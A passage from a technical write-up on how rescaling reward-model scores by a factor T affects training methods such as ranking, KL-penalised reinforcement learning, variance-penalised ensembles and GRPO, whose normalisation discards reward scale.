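| Keeping the highest-scoring response | None |
| Training on pairs chosen by rank | None |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model | Same as multiplying that penalty by $T$ |
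| Average score minus $\lambda$ times the variance | Also weakens the disagreement penalty by a factor of $T$ relative to the average |
| Adding the scores of two reward models, with only one rescaled | Changes their balance and possibly the ranking |

The fourth row follows because the average shrinks by a factor of $T$ but the variance by a factor of $T^2$. Multiplying $\lambda$ by $T$ after recalibrating an ensemble therefore keeps the same trade-off.

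Some training methods remove the scale of the rewards. In its standard form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Scores of 2.49, 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52 then have the same effect as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. This can offset the slow training that Razin and colleagues describe, but it also gives a meaningless difference of 0.01 as much influence as a difference of 1. Calibrated margins therefore can't limit the influence of subtle pairs, because GRPO discards their size.
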